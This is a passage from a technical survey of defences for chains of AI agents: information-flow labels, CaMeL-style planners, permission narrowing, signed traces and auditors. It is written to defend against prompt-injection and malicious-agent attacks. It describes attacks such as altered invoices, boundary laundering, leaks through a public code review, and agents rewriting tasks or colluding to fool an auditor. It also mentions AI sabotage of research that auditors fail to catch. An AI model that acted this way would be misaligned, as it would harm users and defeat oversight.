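3. The planner can use that name in a tool call. The program inserts the content just before the call runs.
4. If a model has to read the content, the planner can ask an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable and keeps the label of the text.
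5. The planner may also open a variable. Its own context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts what it can do afterwards.
6. Before every tool call, the program checks the labels against the company's policy.

If C worked this way and had access to the supplier records, it could take the account number from the records and only the amount from the invoice. The payment tool would require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount. C would never use the false account number, though an attacker could still inflate the amount.

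The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. The table gives the number of successful attacks and, for runs without attacks, the percentage of tasks completed. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
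| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros show that the checks hold when the labels are correct, but not how often a company would label fields correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose.

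The loss of usefulness is large, and some of it is deliberate. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust check forbids. Other failures came from the model mixing up variable names or opening variables unnecessarily. A better model helps with these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to label checks. An agent without these checks is unsafe to leave alone, so it asks a person before each consequential action, and the usual scores don't account for that supervision. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that each agent finished without needing any approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks this way, and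 FIDES finished 50.1%.

The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but tells the planner the policies and makes it justify opening a variable. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. These figures assume that the person approves every legitimate action and stops every attack. People who see many approval requests tend to approve them without checking, so fewer requests may also lead to better decisions.

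### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps all untrusted data away from its planner. The planner makes its plan before any data arrives and can't read what a variable contains.

1. The planner sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short computer program that carries out the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tool results in variables.
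3. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text where the program calls for it, for example to extract an amount.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record the value's sources and its permitted readers.
5. At each tool call, a policy looks at the tags and allows or denies the call.

An injection can change a value but can't add a step. It may determine which branch runs, but only among branches the planner has already written. In the invoice chain, the planner could include a branch that stops the payment if the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier records.

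This protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with GPT-5.2. A user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applications to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applications from a database that also contained a planted instruction, and neither its planner nor the orchestrator's planner saw the text. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to an outsider.

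The researchers call this boundary laundering. A2A's "user" role carries the same risk, because a request with that role may include text from a stranger's file. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can include tool results in their requests to one another, as most can.

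Multi-CaMeL splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner gets only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on tool output, so a parent agent has to put such data in the variables, where it keeps its tags.

Multi-CaMeL was tested on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and arrangement. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded against multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded in the separate setup involved boundary laundering.

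Most of the improvement came from the older models. Without any protection, GPT-4.1 fell for 36.1% of the attacks, Claude Fable 5 for 1.5% and GPT-5.5 for none. This doesn't make GPT-5.5 safe, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and a determined attacker would adapt. CaMeL's advantage is that its main guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The drop in success rate also depends on the model. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Part of the difficulty is that the planner must write code to handle a tool's output without seeing it, so developers have to describe the format of each tool's results in advance.

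### What a blind planner can't notice

Like B, CaMeL's planner is safe from prompt injection because it doesn't read the payload. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the OMNI-LEAK attack with CaMeL running in each agent, and the attack failed in all five trials. The planted instruction never reached the database agent's planner, so nothing prompted it to open the private table. This is an argument for content-blind relays, since each model that reads a file is one more that instructions in the file can manipulate.

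But a planner that can't read the file also can't detect that something is wrong with it. Claude Sonnet 4 often detected the planted text in OMNI-LEAK because it read that text, and it could have warned someone. CaMeL's second model does read the text, but only to answer the planner's queries. Unless a query covers whether the file looks suspicious, the second model has no way to pass a warning to the planner.

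Pramod and colleagues distinguish injections that give an agent a new task from injections that feed false content into its intended task. CaMeL stops the first kind by separating planning from reading. The invoice with the false account number is the second kind, because C was supposed to make a payment and the attacker only changed where it goes. If C's program took the account number from the invoice, C would send the money to the attacker even though the plan was unchanged. Only a policy on the account number, or a branch that compares it with the records, would prevent this.

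Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without such policies, so their result of zero applies only to attacks that change what the agents do. A company would still have to write and test its own policies against false content.

Some false content passes even with policies in place. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. The summary goes to the right person and no check fails. Labels also don't protect against a harmful user, since both systems treat the user's request as trusted. If an attacker divided a harmful task into innocent parts, the systems would trust each part.

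A system can combine the two approaches by having a model with no tools read the file and return only a yes or no on whether it looks suspicious. An injection could make the model return the wrong answer but couldn't make it do anything else. A false "no" leaves the company no worse off than if nobody had checked the file, as long as a "no" doesn't authorize any action.

### Labels that spread to everything

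A language model mixes all its input, and nobody can reliably tell which part of the input produced which part of the output. The cautious rule is to give the output the strictest label that results from combining all the inputs. If a share $p$ of the items an agent reads are untrusted, the chance that its context is still trusted after $n$ items is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of items are untrusted, an agent that reads 20 items stays trusted only about 36% of the time. Reader lists shrink in a similar way, so a text based on enough private sources may have no permitted readers. In practice, the ordinary agent completed only 20% of the Slack tasks when it had to follow the label rules without hiding anything (second row of the AgentDojo table).

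Chains make this worse. In the hop-by-hop model of Laws and colleagues, each agent receives all the work completed so far, so one untrusted result early in the chain makes every later agent's context untrusted. Relays that don't read the payload help because they can forward an untrusted file while their own decisions remain trusted. Labelling each piece of the message separately also helps, as long as the agents don't summarise the pieces together.

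Costa and colleagues describe another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for the messages that influenced a model's answer, regenerates the answer from those messages alone, and gives the new answer only their labels. This allows more actions but requires extra computation.

The combining rule can also be too loose. In the salary example, planners are allowed to read each list, so the rule would also let them read the forbidden combination. The company would have to add a separate rule for the combination.

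### Influence without copied text

Information can also pass between agents when none of the original text is copied. Suppose an agent reads a private medical record and books an appointment with a cardiologist or an oncologist, depending on the diagnosis. The booking contains no text from the record, but anyone who sees it learns something about the patient's diagnosis.

FIDES blocks private data from flowing directly into a message, but an observer can still draw conclusions about that data from which tools the agent uses and in what order. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every action with a visible effect once an agent has read anything private.

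Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to detect such influence after a run finishes. Their program, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of how data moved between tools, agents and memory. For each sensitive action, it finds the untrusted sources that could have reached it and looks for signs that they did.

It starts by comparing the text of the action with the text of the source. It checks whether a unique marker that it added to the source appears in the action, then whether the two share a long sequence of characters, and then whether they have a similar meaning. It also compares the action with small pieces of the source, because a short instruction can get lost in a long document.

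If NeuroTaint finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral. If not, NeuroTaint marks the source as having influenced the action. In the medical example, replacing the diagnosis with a neutral result would change the booking, even though the booking doesn't include the diagnosis.

The researchers compared NeuroTaint with a FIDES-style check on TaintBench, their own set of 400 cases. Untrusted data influenced the action in half of them.

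| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style check |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, of 200 cases with influence | 187 | 108 |
| Falsely flagged, of 200 cases without influence | 16 | 106 |
| Detected, of 40 cases that needed the counterfactual question | 37 | 17 |

The gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate was about 86 points for NeuroTaint and 1 point for the FIDES-style check, which is barely better than chance. But the test favored NeuroTaint. The FIDES-style check treats any route from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as evidence of influence, which suits a system that blocks risky actions in advance much better than one that explains them afterwards. It also flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Those misses may be due more to how the test connected the check to those frameworks than to the use of labels.

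The counterfactual answer is also only a model's estimate of what the agent would have done. NeuroTaint missed three of the 40 cases that depended on that estimate, and ten others in which repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had weakened the trace. Most of its false alarms came from actions that shared a topic with the source or that the model could have produced from general knowledge.

NeuroTaint's audit adds about a quarter of a second per step and runs after the agent has acted, so it can't stop a payment. It also needs the agents' prompts, messages and intermediate reasoning in readable form, so it can't audit Codex's encrypted instructions.

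### Labels lost between agents and companies

A label protects data only as long as it stays attached. In the boundary-laundering attack, the orchestrator had information that the summary was untrusted, but no way to pass that information on in a plain text request. Labels can also be lost when an agent stores data in memory. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that stores a confidential forecast in one session and uses it in a report three days later. The forecast's label disappears at the end of the first session unless the program saves it with the data.

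When a task goes to another company, the sender doesn't control the program that enforces the label. If an outside firm runs C, the company can write "untrusted, finance staff and C only" in A2A's free-form metadata field, but C's program may not recognize the label or may ignore it. "Finance staff" may also mean different people at each company. C can protect itself by treating everything from outside as untrusted, but then it will block or question most of the work it is meant to do.

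The company can still enforce its own secrecy rules by checking the reader list before a file leaves. After that, it has to rely on contracts or on limiting what it gives outside agents in the first place. A signature could prove that nobody changed the label in transit, but not that the sender chose the right label.

### When to remove a label

If labels only become stricter, an agent eventually can't do anything useful with the data, so somebody has to be able to relax them. Relaxing a trust label is called endorsement, and relaxing a secrecy label is called declassification.

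Prudentia lets its user endorse data, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks for the agent, the user can read and endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately. But one careless endorsement then approves all ten actions. An employee who endorsed the altered invoice after only a glance would turn the attacker's account number into trusted data.

Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer declassification in the same way. Whether private information should be revealed depends on who will receive it and why, so they ask the user to approve the specific message instead. Their policy also lets an agent send private data to someone outside the reader list if the decision to send it rests only on trusted data, on the reasoning that the user must have wanted it sent. This is convenient, but it removes the second barrier in a case like OMNI-LEAK if the company has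 wrongly labelled its database as trusted.

FIDES offers a partly automatic alternative, based on how much information an answer can carry. It can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list, and the label records this limit. A policy can then let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, because one bit is too little to carry a new instruction.

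A small answer can still do damage, though. An eight-digit account number carries at most

$$\log_2 10^8 \approx 27$$

bits, which is too little for a useful instruction but enough to redirect a payment. The same arithmetic applies to secrets. If a policy releases yes-or-no answers about private data without counting them, 27 well-chosen questions can reveal a whole account number.

The invoice chain would also need such an exception if B's program checked the account number and told C whether it was right. The answer depends on the supplier records, which C may not read, so under the combining rule C may not receive it. The company would have to declassify that one bit for each invoice, and it should then limit how often anyone can request the check. Otherwise, an outsider who can submit invoices could try different account numbers and learn from the replies which account a supplier uses.

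## Limiting what each agent in the chain may do

Besides using labels to control where data may go, a company can limit what its agents may do, without needing to see the content. If C has permission to pay only one supplier, at the account in the company's records, it can't send money to a stranger, no matter what someone writes in the invoice.

### The confused deputy

The attacker who altered the invoice can't make payments from the company's account, but C can, and it uses that permission on the attacker's behalf when it follows the false line. A program tricked into misusing its authority for someone else is called a confused deputy.

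The term dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an accident on a commercial computer service. A compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

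Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its operator, and had no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would not have had one for that file.

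Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe how the same thing can happen to agents. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One email requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can check the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger rather than the user.

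### What a delegation token records

Agents usually use an access token, a signed piece of data attached to a request, to prove what they are allowed to do. Most systems use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. According to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), OAuth was never designed to efficiently handle agents that delegate to other agents.

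*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends the standard to cover part of this. An agent sends the token it received to an authorization server, optionally with a second token that identifies the agent. The server checks what it receives and issues a new token for the next service. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for the user, and it can include a nested list of earlier actors. When C calls the payment service, its token might list the employee as the user, C as the current actor, B before C, and A before B.

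This record could help an investigator, but it doesn't limit what any agent may do. An agent may request a narrower set of permissions, but the field for doing so is optional, and the server decides what to issue under its own policy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can therefore request and receive permissions that an earlier agent in the chain never held. A carefully configured server would refuse, but the token format doesn't require it to.

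The record of earlier actors is also weaker than it looks. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the token exchange standard treats these actors as "informational only" and has no rules for preserving or validating the path. The paper proposes six ways to do so, but its June version is still a draft.

A token exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the user cancels the payment, C may still be able to make it unless the company has added a way to pass on cancellations.

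### Narrowing permissions at every hop

Attenuation means that an agent can pass on some or all of its permissions but never more than it holds. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a set of permissions as the resources $R$ an agent may use, the types of action $A$ it may take, the classes of data $D$ it may handle, and the combinations of actions $X$ that are forbidden. When agent 1 delegates to agent 2, a program outside both models combines agent 1's permissions with the limits of agent 2's role:

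$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{held}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{held}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

The rule for $A$ and $D$ is the same as for $R$. Agent 2 keeps only what appears in both sets and inherits every prohibition from either. Taking over a later agent in the chain therefore doesn't let an attacker reach more than taking over an earlier one would.

Suppose the company's agents all used to share one finance credential, and the user now approves a single payment of up to $5,000. The permissions of A, B and C would change like this:

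| Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | read any file in the folder, pay any account any amount, delegate freely | fetch this invoice; pay this supplier once, up to $5,000, today; two more hops |
| B | the same | fetch this invoice; pay this supplier once, up to $5,000, within the hour; one more hop |
| C | the same | pay this supplier once, up to $5,000, within five minutes; no more hops |

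A program in front of the payment tool checks C's payment order against C's permissions and the supplier records, and rejects the false account number. It reads only the order, not the invoice, so B can stay content-blind and the file can stay sealed until it reaches C. The attacker could still inflate the amount to as much as $5,000. B can't lower that limit to the amount on the invoice because it hasn't opened the file.

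A and B also end up with permission to pay, which neither needs, because an agent can't pass on a permission it doesn't hold. The first agent must therefore be given every permission the last one needs. The company could avoid this by issuing C's token itself, in a form only C can use, and having B carry it. But it would have to know in advance that C will make the payment, and in a hop-by-hop chain it doesn't.

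An agent can narrow a token by going back to the authorization server, or do it alone with a format such as the macaroon, which dates from 2014. To add a restriction $c_i$ to a macaroon, the agent uses the current signature $s_{i-1}$ as the key for a new one:

$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

HMAC is a keyed function that is impractical to reverse. The agent passes on $s_i$ but not $s_{i-1}$, so the next agent can add restrictions but can't remove any. To check $s_i$, the service that issued the original key recomputes the whole series. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), a manager agent narrows its token to read-only operations before handing it to a database agent. Narrowing the token this way avoids a call to the server at each hop, but the server then has no record of the handover.

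*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The action and the resource must stay the same at each hop, the number of calls and the lifetime can't increase, and the number of further hops allowed must fall. In its banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Like FIDES, AgentCap can also reject a payment recipient that comes only from untrusted text, so C could pay an honest invoice only if the company had marked its supplier records as trusted.

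### Permissions that depend on earlier actions

An agent that may read confidential documents and may also email outsiders can send the documents out without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system therefore records the types of action agents take in a session and keeps a list of forbidden pairs of action types. Once an agent in the chain has read a confidential document, the system blocks all external email for the rest of the session.

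In the salary example, the company could forbid the combination of "list staff names" and "list salaries". The orchestrator could then get either list but not both, and no monitor would have to read the lists. Longer forbidden sequences cover attacks with an intermediate step, such as copying a document to another file before sending it.

Muruaga proves that the list of pairs prevents harmful outcomes if each outcome requires two particular types of action and the list contains that pair. When an agent attempts the second action, the first is already on record, so the system refuses. The proof fails if the list is incomplete, or if the system handles two agents' requests at the same moment and lets each agent take one of the two actions.

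The evaluation used three public sets of attacks. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), Muruaga applied the rules to prepared sequences of actions without running a model. For AgentDojo, a program inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate action, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have followed the injected instructions.

| Test | Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
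|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, one pair missing from the list | stealing data | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent | direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | sending data or money out | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | changing bookings, payments and the like | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 39.9% figure shows how much depends on the list. Much also depends on how the company sorts its tools into types. In ASB, two tools for exporting data got through because they were classed as "write" instead of "send".

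The remaining direct-harm attacks need only one action, of a type the agent is allowed to take. The invoice fraud also uses only permitted actions. The company has to let the agent read an invoice and make a payment because that is its task, and the attacker changes only the account number. Muruaga leaves checks on such details to other safeguards. An attacker can also read a document in one session and send it in the next, because the record restarts with each session.

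These limits also reduce how many ordinary tasks agents complete. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In banking, the share fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusals and to 58.8% with simulated approval.

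Suresh and Gao make permissions depend on an agent's own record too. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal action multiplies it by 0.7. After two such actions the score is 0.392, and the agent can no longer change anything. A third lowers it to 0.274, and the system isolates the agent. This stops an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but someone who can plant instructions could perhaps provoke enough refusals to shut down an honest agent.

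### Channels that outsiders can see

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives each agent a grant covering a purpose, types of data, operations, destinations and the number of further hops allowed. A program outside the model checks every action against the grant, and cancelling one grant cancels all the grants derived from it. The paper also sets out what this kind of check can't do.

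Suppose an agent reviews code that has an unpublished security flaw and is allowed to post its comments in a public repository. The program checks which agent is posting, for what purpose, where, and with what type of data, but not the text or its length.

1. The agent posts a harmless comment, and the program allows it.
2. The agent now puts the details of the flaw in the comment and leaves everything else the same.
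3. The program sees exactly what it saw before, so it has to make the same decision and allow the comment.
4. Anyone who visits the repository can read the secret.

The program's views of the two comments are identical, so the total variation distance between them is 0. The same argument applies to every check that ignores content and volume, wherever a destination is both authorised and visible to outsiders. In the invoice chain, the payment reference is such a destination if C can write free text in it, because the supplier sees it on its bank statement. A fixed format that accepts only an invoice number would nearly close this channel, but enforcing the format requires checking content.

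Tran-Truong and colleagues compared five treatments on 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the permissions the agents held, and on five legitimate messages.

| Treatment | Attacks that leaked the secret, of 26 | Legitimate messages blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 18 | 0 |
| List of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Labels checked against destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Monitor that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
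| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks went through the public code review. The content monitor stopped them, but it also blocked confidential summaries meant for the users who had requested them. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining permissions with a content check for visible channels. Judging by these figures, a monitor that checked only the code review would have stopped every leak and blocked nothing legitimate. But the monitor in the test searched for a known marker in the secret, and a monitor in real use would have to recognise a secret that the agent had reworded.

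In a wider test with 93 attacks, data leaked in 9 cases with DelegateGuard and in 12 with the simple list of destinations. A company that worries only about where data goes would therefore gain little from the more elaborate system. DelegateGuard helped more with other failures. In five further cases an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in another five it tried to send the wrong type of data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten actions, while the list permitted them.

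The leak rate depends mostly on how many of the tested tasks have a visible channel. Only one of the original five did. On three other tasks with visible channels, DelegateGuard leaked in 36 of 84 attacks, but it leaked in none when the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal. In another test, with longer conversations between agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the system reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacks to 9. All 9 leaks came from the code review task, where every attack caused a leak.

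### What permissions can replace

With narrow permissions, the company doesn't have to trust a relay to behave. If an attacker takes over B, the worst B can do with the payment permission in the table is pay the right supplier once, up to $5,000. The company doesn't need to know whether B read the file or what model B runs on. But the company can't tell from permissions whether the supplier delivered the goods, whether the amount is right, or whether a comment gives away a secret. A person or a system has to read the content to check those things.

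Even the protection against a bad relay depends on what the original grant allows and on every action passing through the check. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external destination to the grants for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the checking program worked as before. An agent that can open its own network connection avoids the check.

Attenuation is an old idea, but most systems that apply it to agents are recent proposals, and independent tests are scarce. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research on coding agents, found only two papers on how agents obtain credentials and how a service can trace them back to a person. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing the narrowed permissions into each agent's credentials, but leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later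 papers. The designers of AgentCap, Bounded Agents and DelegateGuard ran their own evaluations. Suresh and Gao report no successful attacks with GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, each run once, and Muruaga devised the attacks meant to get around the system. Surapani and colleagues describe narrowing permissions at every hop as a design intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

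## Signed records and audits of the chain

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a bad agent, but the company still has to find out which agent caused the damage. In a hop-by-hop chain, no agent has seen the whole task. An investigator can reconstruct it afterwards if every agent signs what it sends and links that to what it received. The Verified Execution Trace, designed by Laws and colleagues, is a record of this kind. They also measured what a malicious agent can do without one.

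### What one malicious agent can do

The researchers attacked AgentNet, an existing hop-by-hop system. Four agents each held some of the information needed to solve a task, and in each run one of them, chosen at random, was malicious. They ran each of 20 tasks five times. The table covers only runs in which the malicious agent received the task. The failure rates also leave out runs that the agents got wrong without an attacker.

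| What the malicious agent does | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a false answer | 100% of tasks fail | 100% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Alters the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |
| Pads the task with long extra text | 7.7 times the input tokens | 1.5 times |
| Appoints itself coordinator of all the work | 5.8 times the input tokens | 4.1 times |
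| Asks another agent for its stored tasks | 94% leaked | 55% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the malicious agent received the task in about 70% of the runs, so even an attack that worked whenever it did spoiled only about that share of the tasks. Padding increased token use more than running time, which rose to 1.3 times the usual. The longest delay, 3.2 times the usual time, occurred when one agent appointed itself coordinator in a group running on Qwen3.8-27B. The leakage figures measure how closely the attacker's copies matched the wording of the stored tasks most relevant to the current one, so a figure of 94% doesn't mean the attacker got nearly all of an agent's memory.

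### A chain of signed messages

In the Verified Execution Trace, the message that agent $i$ sends has ten fields:

$$m_i = (\text{ID},\; t_i,\; i,\; D,\; A_i,\; A_{i+1},\; Q_c,\; Q_r,\; P,\; H(m_{i-1})).$$

They are the task number, the time, the step number, the deadline, the sender, the receiver, the result of this step, the remaining work, the list of agents the user allows, and a hash of the previous message. The agent signs a hash of its own message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature:

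$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{A_i}(H(m_i)).$$

It then adds the message and signature to the trace and sends the whole trace to the next agent. In the invoice chain, the trace has three messages when C starts work. All three have the same task number, a deadline of 10:30, and a list that allows A, B and C.

| | Message 0 | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From and to | user to A | A to B | B to C |
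| Time | 10:00:00 | 10:00:05 | 10:00:12 |
| Result of this step | none | none | "invoice found", with the file |
| Remaining work | pay this supplier's invoice | find the invoice and pay it | pay the attached invoice |
| Hash of previous message | none | hash of message 0 | hash of message 1 |
| Signature | user's | A's | B's |

C adds a fourth message when it reports to the user. Several kinds of tampering would now show up:

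- If A extends the deadline or adds an agent to the list, message 1 no longer matches what the user signed in message 0.
- If B removes message 1 and links its own message directly to message 0, the trace has a gap, because the user sent the task to A and not to B.
- If C replaces the invoice with a clean copy after the payment, B's signature no longer fits message 2.
- If B sends C one file and shows an investigator another, both versions have B's signature for the same step of the same task. An honest agent signs only one, so the two together prove that B cheated.

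Before C accepts the task, its program makes five checks:

1. The signatures are valid. C can check B's signature alone, or every signature and hash in the trace.
2. B sent the message, C is the intended receiver, and both are on the user's list.
3. The user's original message is genuine, and nobody has changed its task number, deadline or list.
4. The deadline has not passed, the time is plausible, and the step number fits the message's place in the trace.
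5. C has not already accepted this step of this task. Otherwise someone could make C pay twice by resending the message.

Ordinary code can do all of these checks, so a relay can run them without reading the task. The cryptography takes milliseconds, while a task in the experiment took about 45 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol. Laws and colleagues therefore recommend that every agent check the whole trace.

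The false account number passes every check because the attacker changed the file before B fetched it. B's signature narrows the search, since it proves that the line was in the file when C received it. But it can't show whether an outsider altered the file in the folder or B altered it before signing. To find out, the investigator would need a separate record of what was in the folder.

### The auditor

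After the task, the user can send the trace to an auditor, which goes through it twice. In the cryptographic pass, ordinary code repeats the receivers' checks on the whole trace. It also confirms that the receiver named in each message sent the next one, and that the last message is a result addressed to the user. The auditor can ask every agent for all the versions of the trace that agent has seen, and might obtain B's two files this way.

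The semantic pass looks for agents that followed the protocol and still did harm. A program strips out the signatures and hashes, then lists the agent's assignment at each step, the part it kept, its result and the part it handed on. The program also adds the number of hops and the total time. A language model, in this case GPT-6.1 Sol, reads the list and a description of an attacker's possible goals, then names the malicious agent.

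Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which of two agents is at fault. Suppose C rejects message 2, claiming its signature is invalid. B may have sent a bad signature, or C may be lying to get B into trouble, and nobody else saw the message arrive. The auditor then blames the link between B and C. If the deadline passes without a result, the auditor finds the longest valid trace any agent holds and blames the link between the two agents in its last handover. An agent that repeatedly appears in such pairs would stand out over time. But the proof that one of the two must be malicious assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive, so a network failure could put two honest agents under suspicion.

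| Attack | What exposed it | Malicious agent among the suspects | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the task, altering completed work, padding, self-appointed coordinator | receivers' checks | 100% | 2 |
| False answer, given directly or through another agent | language model | 99% to 100% | 1 |
| False intermediate result | language model | 83% | 1 |
| Always delegating to the least capable agent | language model | 92% | 1 |
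| Sending the task back and forth | language model | 100% | 1 |
| Extracting stored tasks, model names or instructions | language model | 100% | 1 |

The paper's headline figure for correct attribution is 98%, averaged over 13 kinds of attack. This counts a case as correct if the malicious agent was either the only suspect or one of two. The share of cases in which it was the only suspect works out at about 67%.

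The result also depends on the auditor's instructions. When Laws and colleagues told the model to find the agent that made a mistake, using instructions adapted from an earlier benchmark, it found the malicious agent in 64% of cases across seven kinds of attack. When they told it to look for an adversary, the rate rose to 96%. For the theft of one agent's stored tasks, it rose from 14% to 100%.

These tests also assume that agents don't collude. The trace protects each message that an honest agent signs and the message just before it. If B and C were both malicious, they could agree on a false version of message 2 before C passed the trace on, and all the signatures and hashes would still be valid. None of the 13 attacks involves misleading the auditor, although Tomašev and colleagues list this as a threat, since an agent can hide instructions in its work for the model that checks it.

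### Whether there was an attack at all

The auditor's instructions state that exactly one agent is an adversary and that the auditor must name someone even if no agent is obviously malicious. With four agents, a random guess would be right at least a quarter of the time. More importantly, the auditor has a 100% false-alarm rate on honest traces by design, because it must accuse an agent even when none is guilty.

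In the earlier batch of 100,000 tasks with 100 unsafe ones, the semantic pass would find about 97 culprits and blame about 99,900 innocent agents. It would also handle the invoice fraud poorly, because the instructions don't allow the answer that an outsider changed the file.

Laws and colleagues expect the user to call the auditor after noticing a wrong answer, a high bill or signs of a leak, rather than run it on every task. The assumption of guilt is reasonable for that purpose. But some attacks are hard to notice. When the malicious agent stole stored tasks from agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, the system still answered 83% to 90% of the tasks correctly, compared with 91% normally, and took at most 1.3 times as long.

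Deciding whether anything is wrong can be much harder than picking a culprit. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors had 90 minutes to judge whether an AI system had sabotaged a research project. Their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for the others. If 1% of real projects involved sabotage, only about 1.6% of the projects flagged at a threshold of 50% would actually have been sabotaged. Research transcripts are probably also harder to judge than short chains of messages, which would explain part of the gap between this result and the 98%.

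The mix of cases in a test can hide how often a detector raises false alarms. In one test in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the runs were failures, and 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were correct. If 1% of runs were failures, only about 6% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The choice of harmless runs also matters. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of difficult ones.

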